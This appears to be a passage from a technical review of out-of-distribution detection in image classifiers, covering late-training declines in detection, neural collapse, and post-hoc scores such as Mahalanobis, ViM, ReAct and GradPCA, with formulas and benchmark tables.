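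Mixup trains a network on weighted averages of two examples and of their labels. In *Provably Learning Diverse Features in Multi-View Data with Midpoint Mixup*, Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues (2022) analysed Midpoint Mixup, which gives both examples equal weight. The target for an even mixture of a car and a cat is a probability of 0.5 for each class, so the network cannot fit it by making one logit ever larger. For a family of data distributions with two features per class, they proved that ordinary training can leave a two-layer convolutional network with only one learned feature for almost all classes, while with Midpoint Mixup the network learns both features for every class.

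This result requires no ensemble or teacher network, which shows that the missing features result from the training objective and not from the network's size. Chidambaram and colleagues found the same advantage on image benchmarks, but they had modified the images to give each class several features. Their experiments therefore support the account of how training determines which features a network learns, but they do not establish how often classes in unmodified photographs have several features to learn.

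## Late training: how separation can shrink, and what neural collapse does to it

In Allen-Zhu and Li's model, a network ends its training by memorising the examples it cannot classify by their features, which hardly changes its response to other inputs. Late training may do more harm in real networks. Several research groups have found that unfamiliar inputs become harder to detect during this stage, even though accuracy on familiar inputs usually keeps rising slowly.

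### A peak before the end

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Unleashing Mask*, measured OOD detection throughout training. They trained DenseNet-101, a 101-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs (passes through the data), gradually lowering the learning rate from 0.1. They used the energy score to separate CIFAR-10 from three OOD datasets.

FPR95 was lowest at around epoch 60 and then rose. The loss on new CIFAR-10 pictures was still falling, so this was not overfitting in the usual sense. After epoch 60, the network became more confident about both familiar and unfamiliar pictures, and their scores overlapped more at epoch 100 than at epoch 60. Separation was also better at an intermediate stage than at the end with other learning-rate schedules, with a wide residual network, or with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data.

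Comparing the best stage with the last one somewhat exaggerates the decline, since the best of many noisy measurements will usually beat the last even without a trend. Detection is noisy late in training. *Average of Pruning* (2023) reports that AUROC varies sharply between neighbouring checkpoints (saved copies of the network) in the final stage. In *GROOD* (2023), the AUROC of a Mahalanobis detector on far OOD sets had a standard deviation of about one percentage point over the last 15 epochs of training on CIFAR-100. The full curves are better evidence of a real decline, because FPR95 kept rising while the loss kept falling.

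### Atypical examples

Zhu and colleagues found that many of the training pictures the network still misclassified at epoch 60 were unusual for their class. They suggest that fitting these pictures makes the network confident about a wider range of inputs, including unfamiliar ones. For example, to fit a picture of a bird almost hidden by leaves, the network may have to treat leaves as a sign of birds.

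To test this, they trained the epoch-60 network further on small sets of either atypical or typical pictures. Before this further training, the network classified 3.5% of the smallest atypical CIFAR-10 set correctly, and all of the matching typical set. Across two datasets, two network designs and three set sizes, FPR95 was higher after training on atypical pictures than on typical ones in all twelve comparisons, by between 0.5 and 14.5 percentage points.

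The direction of the effect is consistent, but its size is hard to interpret. DenseNet-101 had an AUROC of 81.5% after training on 200 atypical CIFAR-10 pictures and 82.9% after training on 200 typical ones. The network that completed ordinary training had 92.1%, so most of the drop came from training on so few pictures, whether typical or atypical.

Their remedy tries to return a finished network to the earlier stage. It first deletes a small random share of the weights and measures the average training loss of the damaged network, $\hat\ell$. Atypical pictures contribute much of this loss because the network's answers on them are the most fragile. The method then restores the weights and trains the network to minimise

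$$|\ell(f) - \hat\ell| + \hat\ell$$

where $\ell(f)$ is its current training loss. If $\hat\ell$ is 0.6 and the current loss is 0.1, gradient descent on this expression raises the loss. If the current loss is 0.9, it lowers it. A second version, UMAP, leaves the weights alone and learns which ones to switch off for detection, so the original network can still do the classifying. The table gives percentages for DenseNet-101 with the energy score.

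| Familiar data | Version | AUROC | FPR95 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Original | 92.1 | 42.7 | 94.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Raised loss | 93.7 | 33.3 | 92.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | UMAP | 94.0 | 30.7 | 94.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Original | 76.3 | 78.5 | 74.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Raised loss | 76.2 | 74.1 | 64.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | UMAP | 75.6 | 72.2 | 74.9 |

On CIFAR-100, FPR95 improved but AUROC did not, and raising the loss lowered accuracy by ten points. The remedy also only holds the average loss at a higher level, without identifying which pictures are atypical, so its success would also fit the simpler explanation that driving the loss towards zero inflates confidence on all inputs.

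The usual form of early stopping, keeping the checkpoint with the best accuracy, did not solve the problem. When Zhu and colleagues tried it, FPR95 fell only from 38.3% to 37.8%. Accuracy was still rising after detection had begun to decline, so accuracy can't be used to decide when to stop.

### Longer training and better classifiers

Other studies have found similar declines. In *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021), a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10 kept gaining accuracy with more epochs, but its detection of SVHN seemed to get worse after 200. *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection* (2022) tracked pretrained language models as they learned to classify text. Longer training hurt detection for all but one combination of model and detection method, and it affected FPR95 more than AUROC.

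*OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) extends the finding to Glow, a generative model that learns how likely images are instead of assigning them to classes. Partly trained versions often matched or beat fully trained ones at detecting unfamiliar inputs. The study suggests that colours, textures and other low-level features prominent early in training are enough to tell many datasets apart. The explanation based on atypical members of a class can't account for this result, because Glow has no hard class labels to memorise.

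These declines don't necessarily contradict the common finding that more accurate classifiers are better detectors. Zhu and colleagues point out that the declines appear within a single network as it trains, while the other finding comes from comparing different networks. DenseNet-101 was slightly more accurate than their wide residual network and detected unfamiliar inputs better, yet by the end of training both networks detected them less well than they had at their best.

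Even between networks, higher accuracy does not always come with better OOD detection. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 56 ResNet-50 models trained on ImageNet in different ways, using 21 detection methods and eight OOD sets. Detection improved with accuracy up to a point, but declined when advanced training recipes raised accuracy beyond the baseline. No single combination of recipe and detector was always best. The recipes differ in more than training length, so the study does not isolate the effect of extra epochs.

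### The geometry of neural collapse

When a network memorises an atypical picture, the picture's feature vector tends to move closer to those of the rest of its class. If training continues long after the network classifies every training example correctly, the feature vectors of all the examples move closer to those of their class. Papyan, Han and Donoho described the resulting pattern in 2020 and called it neural collapse.

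Let $\mu_c$ be the average feature vector of class $c$, $\mu_G$ the average over all classes, and $C$ the number of classes. Neural collapse consists of four tendencies:

- The features of each class shrink towards their average $\mu_c$.
- The centred averages $\mu_c - \mu_G$ become equally long, and the cosine of the angle between any two of them approaches $-1/(C-1)$.
- The output weights $w_c$ point in the same directions as the centred averages.
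- The network's prediction becomes the class whose average is nearest.

With three classes, the cosine is −1/2, so the averages lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, at the corners of an equilateral triangle. If the overall average is at the origin, they could be at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). With ten classes, the angle is about 96 degrees. For any number of classes $C$, this arrangement gives the widest equal spacing possible and needs only $C-1$ dimensions. In a feature layer with 512 units, training examples from ten fully collapsed classes differ along only nine directions and are identical along the other 503.

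Cross-entropy rewards this arrangement. Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2024), in *Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization*, cite earlier proofs that, if no feature vector is longer than $\rho$, the average loss over equally common classes is at least

$$\log\left(1 + (C-1)\,e^{-\rho\,\lVert W\rVert_F\,\sqrt{C}/(C-1)}\right)$$

where $\lVert W\rVert_F$ is the overall size of the output weights. With three classes, $\rho = 2$ and $\lVert W\rVert_F = 3$, the limit is about 0.011. Only fully collapsed features reach it.

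This result treats the features as numbers that training can set freely. When Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, placed several linear layers between such features and the output, collapse was no longer always the best solution. They proved that with three or more layers and at least four classes, it remains a local optimum, but other arrangements do better. These use fewer directions. For weights of equal size, the logits under collapse have a total size of

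$$\left(\frac{r}{C-1}\right)^{L/2}$$

relative to those of an arrangement with $r$ equally strong directions, where $L$ is the number of layers. With ten classes, five directions and four layers, the ratio is 0.31. The alternative therefore gives logits about three times as large and a lower loss, although its classes are less well separated in angle. Garrod and colleagues also proved that random starting weights in very wide networks push early training towards collapse, which may be why it is so common in practice.

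### Could collapse help detection?

Neural collapse describes only the features of training examples, so we can't infer from it where the features of unfamiliar inputs will end up. Tight in-distribution clusters make unfamiliar inputs easier to detect if their features remain scattered. But if the network maps those features onto the same few directions as the training features, some unfamiliar inputs will fall inside the clusters.

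Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, found that layers with stronger collapse were better at detecting unfamiliar inputs, but their features generalised less well to new data. They therefore weakened collapse in some layers and enforced it in others, and the resulting networks did well at both detection and generalisation.

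Several detectors rely on the geometry directly. Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, start from the first and third tendencies, which together imply that a training example's centred feature vector $h - \mu_G$ ends up pointing along the output weights of its class. Their detector, NCI, measures how nearly this holds for a new input and adds a term for the size of its features:

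$$\text{NCI}(x) = \cos(w_c,\, h - \mu_G)\,\lVert w_c\rVert_2 + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert_1$$

Here $c$ is the predicted class, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term. Liu and Qin argue that training pushes ID features, but not OOD features, outwards to form the collapsed arrangement.

Separation does not require full collapse. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, ID features were, from early in training, more closely aligned with the weights than SVHN features were. By epoch 50, NCI had an AUROC of 94.4%, compared with 91.3% for MSP. NCI's advantage over MSP depends on the benchmark. In *MahaVar*, Kim and Yoon (2026) measured average AUROCs of 90.4% for NCI and 89.9% for MSP on CIFAR-10, and 85.2% for NCI and 80.8% for MSP on ImageNet.

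NECO, which Ben Ammar and colleagues introduced in 2024, projects a feature vector onto the few directions that ID features occupy and divides the projection's length by the length of the whole vector. This works if OOD features lie mostly in the other directions. In the ImageNet comparison in *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2026), NECO had an AUROC of 95.7% for pictures of textures but only 69.4% for the nature photographs in iNaturalist. Its average over seven OOD sets was 75.0%, about the same as that of MSP.

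One possible reason is that inputs resembling several classes do not lie at right angles to those classes. In *BootOOD*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) assume that such inputs fall between the class averages. They first train a classifier until it approaches collapse, then mix pairs of features from different classes and train the network to place the mixtures closer to the centre than real features. With ten perfectly collapsed classes, an even mixture of two class averages is already only two-thirds as far from the centre as either average. An extra output head learns to recognise the smaller distances from the centre during training, but detection afterwards uses ordinary scores. Wang and colleagues report that BootOOD beat other methods that use no real outliers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 (a 200-class version of ImageNet), especially for OOD classes similar to the familiar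 ones.

### Equal norms and the effect of normalisation

BootOOD relies on neural collapse to make ID features equally long, so that much shorter features stand out. Haas and colleagues argue that the same tendency can remove this difference in length, because a network may learn to give familiar and unfamiliar inputs features of about the same length.

A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs produced features with nearly the same average norm for CIFAR-10 pictures, SVHN house numbers, random noise and pictures with shuffled pixels. The norms varied little within each group. The norms of the CIFAR-10 features had also become more alike during training, as neural collapse predicts.

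Their remedy is to divide each feature vector by its length before the output layer during training. All features then have length one when the loss is computed, so reducing the loss does not require equalising their original lengths. At test time, the original length serves as the detection score.

Normalisation also makes these lengths grow. Changing the length of a feature vector no longer affects the loss, so the gradient with respect to the vector is always perpendicular to it:

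$$\left\langle \frac{\partial L}{\partial h},\, h \right\rangle = 0$$

A step at right angles to a vector makes it longer. For example, a step of 1 takes a vector of length 10 to a length of $\sqrt{101}$, or about 10.05. A feature vector that moves a lot during training therefore ends up long, unless weight decay shrinks it again. Haas and colleagues confirmed that, among training images, the feature vectors with the largest final norms had moved most. So the norm reflects how far training has moved an input's features, similar to the distance from the starting point that Huang and colleagues used as a score.

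The table gives the AUROC of the feature norm in percent, for ordinary networks and for networks trained with normalised features.

| Network and familiar data | SVHN, ordinary | SVHN, normalised | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 77.8 | 97.4 | 81.0 | 88.7 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 85.8 | 98.6 | 77.7 | 90.4 |
| Compact transformer, CIFAR-10 | 62.2 | 92.0 | 70.9 | 89.7 |
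| ConvNeXt-Tiny, CIFAR-10 | 82.1 | 88.4 | 82.2 | 85.5 |
| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet | 65.7 | 85.4 | 63.5 | 62.0 |

Normalisation clearly makes the norm more informative, except in the near pair of TinyImageNet and CIFAR-100. But the results from ordinary networks do not show that collapse removed all the information from the features. Zhang and colleagues found that MSP alone had an AUROC of about 88% on near OOD sets for ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, almost the same as the 88.7% for the normalised ResNet-18.

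The link to collapse is less certain than the benefit of normalisation. Park and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 92.4% from the norms of an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. According to Haas and colleagues, that network trained for 800 epochs, which should have produced more collapse and therefore less informative norms. This does not refute the explanation, because the two studies differ in other ways, including how they define the norm. However, collapse alone evidently does not make norms useless.

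Extending training from 60 to 350 epochs still raised the normalised ResNet-18's FPR95 for SVHN from 14.8% to 25.2%, though the CIFAR-100 figure fell slightly. For the normalised ResNet-50, extending training from 100 to 350 epochs raised FPR95 from 7.8% to 24.8% for SVHN and from 49.3% to 54.6% for CIFAR-100. Pressure to equalise the norms can't easily explain these increases, since normalisation had removed that pressure.

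### Distances to all the classes

Mahalanobis detectors use only the distance to the nearest class. Kim and Yoon noticed that the other distances contain information too. A familiar input is usually close to one class average and far from all the others, so its distances vary a lot. An unfamiliar input is more often moderately far from every class. Their detector, MahaVar, therefore adds the variance of the distances to the usual score:

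$$S(x) = -\min_c d_c(x) + \alpha\,\text{Var}_c\,[d_c(x)]$$

Here $d_c(x)$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the average of class $c$, after scaling the feature vector to length one.

The theory uses ordinary distances and assumes a relaxed form of collapse. All class averages must be exactly the same distance $K$ apart in the collapsed arrangement, and every ID feature must lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of its class average, where $\varepsilon < K/2$. This must hold for new ID inputs as well as training examples. Kim and Yoon prove that the variance of the squared distances for an ID input is then between

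$$\frac{(C-1)K^4}{C^2}(1-\gamma)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{(C-1)K^4}{C^2}(1+\gamma)^2 + \frac{2\varepsilon^2K^2(C-2)}{C}$$

with $\gamma = (\varepsilon/K)\sqrt{2C/(C-1)}$. In the three-class example, $K^2 = 3$, and an input exactly at its class average has squared distances of 0, 3 and 3, with a variance of 2. If $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the variance must lie between 1.62 and 2.44.

A second theorem compares ID and OOD inputs, using features centred on the overall average and scaled to length one. If $R$ is the length of the class averages, every ID input has a higher variance than an OOD input $x$ whose scaled features $\hat h(x)$ satisfy

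$$\max_c\,|\hat h(x)\cdot\mu_c| < \frac{R(R-\varepsilon)}{\sqrt{C-1}}$$

The OOD features must therefore be nearly perpendicular to every class average. With $R = 0.95$ and $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the limit is 0.17 for ten classes but only 0.017 for 1,000. On ImageNet, an unfamiliar animal that even slightly resembles one familiar species would probably exceed the limit.

Another result removes this condition but requires ID features to lie entirely within the directions spanned by the class averages. The variance is then at least as high for every ID input as for any OOD input. The reason is that, under the same exact spacing of the averages, the variance equals

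$$\frac{4R^2}{C-1}\,\lVert P\hat h(x)\rVert_2^2$$

where $P$ keeps only the part of the vector in those directions. This is a constant times the square of the quantity NECO measures, apart from how each method finds the directions. The table adds a third dimension to the three-class example and compares four feature vectors of length one.

| Feature vector | Cosine with nearest class | Share of length in the class plane | Variance of squared distances |
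|---|---|---|---|
| At a class average: (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Between two classes: (0.5, 0.87, 0) | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Partly outside the plane: (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.72 |
| Perpendicular to the plane: (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The distance to the nearest class distinguishes the second vector, which lies halfway between two classes, from the first, but the variance does not. Conversely, two inputs at the same distance from their nearest class can have different variances if one lies partly outside the plane. This helps explain why the variance alone had an average AUROC of only 59.9% on ImageNet, while adding it to the nearest distance improved AUROC from 87.8% to 88.6% and FPR95 from 47.4% to 44.7%.

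Trained networks only partly meet the assumptions. The collapsed arrangement of 1,000 classes needs at least 999 dimensions. ResNet-50 has 2,048 and the transformer Swin-B has 1,024, and AUROC rose by about 1.2 percentage points in each. ViT-B, another transformer, has only 768, and its AUROC rose by 0.3 points. Kim and Yoon also tested a much weaker version of the requirement that ID features lie within the class directions. In all 22 combinations of network and dataset with enough dimensions, ID features on average had a larger share of their squared length in those directions than OOD features did. This supports using the score, but many individual inputs could still be exceptions to the average. The condition on OOD inputs is even harder to check in advance, because nobody knows which unfamiliar inputs a network will meet.

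### Simple images and neglected directions

Collapse could make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect even when the neglected directions contain a useful signal. Peng and colleagues argue that distance-based detectors miss this signal because the class directions dominate the calculation. They report a "simplicity paradox", in which such detectors flag complex unfamiliar photographs but miss sensor noise and plain images such as handwritten digits.

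Suppose ID features have a standard deviation of 1 along the class directions and 0.05 along the others. If an input is normal in the class directions but deviates by 0.3 in the others, that deviation adds little to an ordinary distance, even though it is six standard deviations. Peng and colleagues' method, D-KNN, therefore splits each feature vector into a part along the class directions and a part along the others. It finds the distance to nearby training examples for each part, then rescales both distances by their normal spread before combining them.

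They prove that the error of such a rescaled score vanishes as collapse becomes perfect. If $\sigma$ is the spread of the ID scores and $\Delta$ is the gap between the average ID and OOD scores, at most a share $4\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ of ID inputs falls on the wrong side of a threshold halfway between the two averages. But they assume that $\Delta$ stays above a fixed value while $\sigma$ shrinks to zero. If training also suppresses the neglected directions for OOD inputs, $\Delta$ may shrink too. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) reports an especially severe loss of directions in networks trained on data from a single domain.

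In a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-100, an ordinary nearest-neighbour detector had an FPR95 of 31.3% on MNIST digits, and D-KNN lowered it to 2.3%. The average over seven OOD sets fell from 36.8% to 26.7%. The ordinary detector already did better on digits than on the average OOD set, so its result is not much of a paradox. The Mahalanobis detector's result is closer to one, because at the 95% threshold it accepted all the digits as familiar but only 44.3% of the SVHN house numbers.

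On the same network, MaxLogit accepted only 0.01% of the digits. If collapse has aligned the output weights with the class averages, the logits depend only on the class directions, so at least some of the signal that reveals the digits must lie in those directions rather than in the neglected ones. The network responds to these simple images quite differently from familiar pictures, but the Mahalanobis calculation misses the difference.

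## Detection scores and what each one reads

Post-hoc scores, such as MaxLogit and the Mahalanobis distance, summarise a trained network's response to an input without changing the network. Most use the size of the outputs, the distance to training features, directions that familiar inputs leave unused, reshaped activations, or gradients. In the formulas below, a higher score means a more familiar input.

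### Output size

The simplest scores need only the logits:

$$\text{MSP} = \max_c p_c, \qquad \text{MaxLogit} = \max_c z_c, \qquad \text{Energy} = \log \sum_c e^{z_c}$$

MSP works if the network is less certain about unfamiliar inputs. MaxLogit works if unfamiliar inputs provide only weak evidence for even the best-supported class, as in the multi-view model when an input contains none of the learned features. Energy adds up the evidence for all classes. The table compares two sets of logits that differ by a constant.

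| Score | Logits 2, 1, 0 | Logits 12, 11, 10 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| MaxLogit | 2 | 12 |
| Energy | 2.41 | 12.41 |

Because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, MSP discards their overall level, while MaxLogit and energy keep it. The three scores are related by

$$\text{Energy} = \text{MaxLogit} - \log \text{MSP}$$

so between two inputs with the same largest logit, the one with the more confident prediction has the lower energy.

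ODIN, the method that Liang and colleagues introduced, divides the logits by a temperature $T$ and slightly alters the image before computing MSP:

$$\text{ODIN}(x) = \max_c \frac{e^{z_c(\tilde x)/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k(\tilde x)/T}}, \qquad \tilde x = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x \log \max_c p_c^{T}(x)\right)$$

Here $p_c^T$ is the probability at temperature $T$, and $\varepsilon$ sets the size of the alteration. The alteration usually raises confidence more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. A high temperature keeps the probabilities of very confident predictions from all being close to 1.

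### Distance to training features

The Mahalanobis score is the negative distance to the nearest class average:

$$\text{Maha}(x) = -\min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_c)$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the features around their class averages, pooled over all classes, so a deviation counts for less in directions where familiar features vary a lot. A nearest-neighbour detector makes no assumption about the shape of the classes. It scales feature vectors to length one and uses the negative distance to the $k$-th closest training example:

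$$\text{KNN}(x) = -\lVert \hat h(x) - \hat h_{(k)} \rVert, \qquad \hat h = h/\lVert h\rVert$$

The feature space singularity distance is also a distance score, but it measures how far features are from their common starting point.

The Mahalanobis score works very well on some networks and poorly on others that classify equally well. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, traced much of this inconsistency to the feature norm. The score treats each class $c$ as a Gaussian cloud with mean $\mu_c$ and a covariance $\Sigma$ shared by all classes. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, features in such a cloud would have nearly the same norm, close to $\sqrt{\text{tr}(\Sigma) + \lVert\mu_c\rVert^2}$. In SwinV2-B, an image transformer, norms varied far more than this, both within and between classes.

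Suppose two equally common classes have average feature vectors of length 10 and 2, and the standard deviation within each class is a tenth of that length in every direction, or 1 and 0.2. The pooled variance is $(1 + 0.04)/2 = 0.52$. An unfamiliar input has a feature vector of length 2 that points 30 degrees away from the average of the second class. It lies 1.04 from that average, more than five times the class's standard deviation. But its squared Mahalanobis distance is only $1.04^2/0.52 \approx 2.1$, hardly more than the 1.9 of a member of the first class that lies one standard deviation from its average. The unfamiliar input passes as familiar because the pooled covariance is too wide for the class with short features.

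Mahalanobis++ divides every feature vector by its length before estimating the averages and the covariance, and does the same to each test input's feature vector. In the example, both classes then have a spread of about 0.1, and the squared distance of the unfamiliar input rises to about 27.

A small feature norm lowers MaxLogit, which correctly marks an OOD input as unfamiliar, but it also lowers the plain Mahalanobis distance, which wrongly marks the input as familiar. When Müller and Hein artificially shortened the features of OOD inputs, the Mahalanobis score detected fewer of these inputs, and lengthening the features had the opposite effect.

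Normalising the features lowered SwinV2-B's FPR95 on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3% and made the class covariances more similar. Average FPR95 across 44 ImageNet models and five OOD datasets fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. Only three models did worse. Two were transformers whose feature norms already varied about as much as the Gaussian model predicts, so there was little to correct. The third was a ResNet-50.

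The researchers also tested 17 kinds of simple synthetic image, such as solid black ones, which tend to produce short feature vectors. In three networks, the plain score accepted more than 10% of the images for 5, 10 and 14 of the 17 kinds respectively, while Mahalanobis++ never did. Short features may also partly explain why the Mahalanobis detector accepted the handwritten digits in Peng and colleagues' tests, since those digits received very low logits, which would be consistent with short features.

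### Directions that familiar inputs leave unused

ViM subtracts a penalty from the energy score:

$$\text{ViM}(x) = \log\sum_c e^{z_c} - \alpha\,\lVert R\,h(x)\rVert$$

$R$ keeps only the part of the feature vector that lies outside the main directions of variation in the training data. An unfamiliar input may have a large component outside those directions even if its logits look normal. The factor $\alpha$ puts the penalty on the same scale as the logits. NECO, a detector inspired by neural collapse, compares lengths in a similar way.

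*Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zöngür, Hesse and Roth, 2025) uses a singular value decomposition of the output weights to choose directions in feature space by how strongly they change the logits. One of the weakest directions raises all the logits equally, for example from 2, 1, 0 to 12, 11, 10. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, this direction almost exactly matched the one with the smallest nonzero singular value. It also overlapped strongly with the direction in which the training features varied most, so a method that selects only low-variance directions would miss it.

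They split each feature vector into a part that largely decides the class and a part with little effect, chosen so that both have about the same average length. For the second part, $a$, the score is

$$S(x) = -\log\left(1 - \frac1N \sum_{i=1}^N \cos(a_i, a)\right)$$

where $a_1, \dots, a_N$ are the most similar training examples from a random tenth of the training set. The table gives the AUROC in percent when the same score uses different parts of the vector.

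| Part of the feature vector | Near OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Directions that decide the class | 70.2 | 76.3 |
| Whole vector | 71.8 | 87.8 |
| Directions with little effect on the class | 67.5 | 92.7 |

Zöngür and colleagues suggest that training pulls all inputs, including unfamiliar ones, towards the class directions, while the neglected directions keep the varied responses of a random network. The results for far OOD inputs fit this account, but it is incomplete because training also changes the earlier layers that produce the neglected components. The neglected directions did worst on near OOD inputs, so the full method, ActSub, combines the two parts.

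### Reshaped activations

ReAct limits every activation in the feature vector to a maximum $c$ and then computes the energy as usual:

$$h_i' = \min(h_i, c)$$

The rationale for capping activations is that unfamiliar inputs sometimes produce a few abnormally large ones. Suppose a class gives each of four features a weight of 1. A familiar input with activations 2, 2, 2 and 2 gets a logit of 8, and an unfamiliar one with activations 1, 0, 9 and 0 gets 10. Capping each activation at 3 leaves the familiar input's logit at 8 but lowers the unfamiliar input's to 4.

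ASH instead sets the smallest activations to zero, on the view that they are mostly noise, and enlarges the rest. In the version called ASH-S,

$$h_i' = \begin{cases} h_i\,e^{s/s_{\text{top}}} & \text{if } h_i \text{ is among the largest} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $s$ is the sum of all the activations and $s_{\text{top}}$ is the sum of those it keeps. SCALE, a later method, enlarges all activations by the same kind of factor without deleting any, and works at least as well.

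These rules began as empirical tricks. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, derive similar ones by minimising

$$-D_{KL} + \alpha\left[I(Z;\tilde Z) - \beta\, I(\tilde Z;Y)\right]$$

$D_{KL}$ measures how far apart ID and OOD inputs are in their reshaped features $\tilde Z$. The bracket penalises information that $\tilde Z$ keeps about the original features $Z$, but rewards information about $Y$, the label for whether the input is OOD. In an analysis that treats each feature independently, neither clipping large values nor deleting small ones suits every kind of unfamiliar input. Clipping goes with a stronger penalty, which noisier OOD data need, while deleting suits OOD features with heavier tails.

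### Gradients

GradNorm measures how strongly an input would change the output weights if the network were trained to predict all classes equally. The derivative of that loss with respect to each logit is $p_c - 1/C$, and the gradient multiplies it by the feature vector, so the score is

$$\text{GradNorm}(x) = \lVert h\rVert_1 \sum_c \left|p_c - \tfrac1C\right|$$

It is high when the features are large and the prediction is confident.

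GradPCA uses the direction of the gradient instead of its size. Seleznova, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *GradPCA*, start from a change in the tangent kernel during training. In a trained classifier, two examples of the same class usually have similar gradients, and examples of different classes much less similar ones. The gradients of familiar inputs therefore lie close to a small set of directions, about one per class. The method averages the gradients of each class, finds the main directions of variation among these averages, and measures how much of a new input's gradient lies along them:

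$$\text{GradPCA}(x) = \frac{\lVert P\,\bar g(x)\rVert}{\lVert \bar g(x)\rVert}$$

Here $\bar g(x)$ is the gradient of the network's output for $x$ minus the average gradient, and $P$ keeps only the part of $\bar g(x)$ along the main directions. If $\bar g(x)$ has length 5 and that part has length 4, the score is 0.8.

Seleznova and colleagues also prove a guarantee for scores of this type. Suppose the features of familiar inputs (gradients, in this case) occupy exactly $C$ directions, the weakest of which has variance $\lambda_C$, and the estimated covariance matrix is off by at most $\varepsilon$. Any input whose squared score is below

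$$1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{\lambda_C - \varepsilon}$$

then lies outside the familiar distribution. With $\lambda_C = 1.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the limit is 0.8. The guarantee is one-sided, since an input above the limit may also be unfamiliar. In practice nobody knows $\varepsilon$, and the gradients of real data only roughly follow the assumed structure, so the theorem supports the design of the score more than it certifies individual decisions.

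Curvature measures how quickly the gradient itself changes. Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured the curvature of the loss with respect to a network's weights. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the largest curvature averaged 203 for familiar data, 1,228 for near OOD and 3,417 for far OOD data. Computing this for every input would be slow, so their score, FOLD, uses the total curvature of the energy with respect to the feature vector. For a linear output layer this equals

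$$\sum_c p_c \lVert w_c\rVert^2 - \Big\lVert \sum_c p_c w_c\Big\rVert^2$$

and a low value indicates a familiar input. The expression is the spread of the output weight vectors, weighted by the predicted probabilities. It is zero when one class has all the probability, and larger when the competing classes have very different weights.

FOLD computes the probabilities from $h/\lVert h\rVert^\alpha$, which removes part of the effect of feature length. Removing all of it worked well on CIFAR-10 but failed on ImageNet-200, where FOLD's AUROC was 88.7% with partial normalisation and 62.2% with full. Energy's AUROC fell from 87.5% without normalisation to 64.9% with full, while MSP's stayed at about 87%. A likely reason is that full normalisation makes the logits very small. The energy of small logits is approximately $\log C$ plus their average, so the largest logit affects the score little more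 than the others do. Mahalanobis++ avoids this problem because it compares normalised inputs with normalised training features and does not use the logits.

### No score wins everywhere

The table gives AUROC percentages from OpenOOD v1.5, as Park and colleagues reproduce them in their study of flatness. Each figure is an average over all the near and far OOD sets for one familiar dataset. The networks are ResNet-18s, except for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K.

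| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 89.8 | 78.6 | 87.4 | 81.6 |
| MaxLogit | 89.9 | 80.1 | 87.8 | 84.3 |
| Energy | 90.0 | 80.2 | 87.5 | 84.0 |
| ODIN | 86.3 | 79.5 | 87.1 | 83.6 |
| Mahalanobis | 87.9 | 65.8 | 69.6 | 66.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | 92.2 | 81.7 | 88.5 | 82.6 |
| ViM | 91.9 | 79.5 | 86.2 | 84.4 |
| ReAct | 89.3 | 80.5 | 88.1 | 87.2 |
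| ASH | 77.4 | 79.8 | 89.3 | 88.7 |

ASH is the best of these scores on both ImageNet datasets and the worst on CIFAR-10. With $\alpha$ set by hand, FOLD averages 87.2% over the four datasets, compared with 86.3% for ReAct. But when an automatic procedure chooses $\alpha$ without OOD data, FOLD averages 86.2% and is no longer ahead of ReAct.

Training can change the ranking even when the architecture stays the same. The 44 models that Müller and Hein tested include a standard ResNet-50 and one trained with a contrastive loss, which pulls features of the same class together and pushes other features apart. The table gives the average FPR95 of these two models over five OOD datasets, in percent.

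| Score | Standard ResNet-50 | Contrastive ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 72.0 | 54.0 |
| Energy | 95.9 | 47.3 |
| ReAct | 99.4 | 42.1 |
| ASH | 80.3 | 40.6 |
| Nearest neighbours | 67.8 | 47.0 |
| ViM | 53.1 | 72.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 49.5 | 95.5 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 52.0 | 44.5 |

The plain Mahalanobis score is the best of the eight on one network and the worst on the other.

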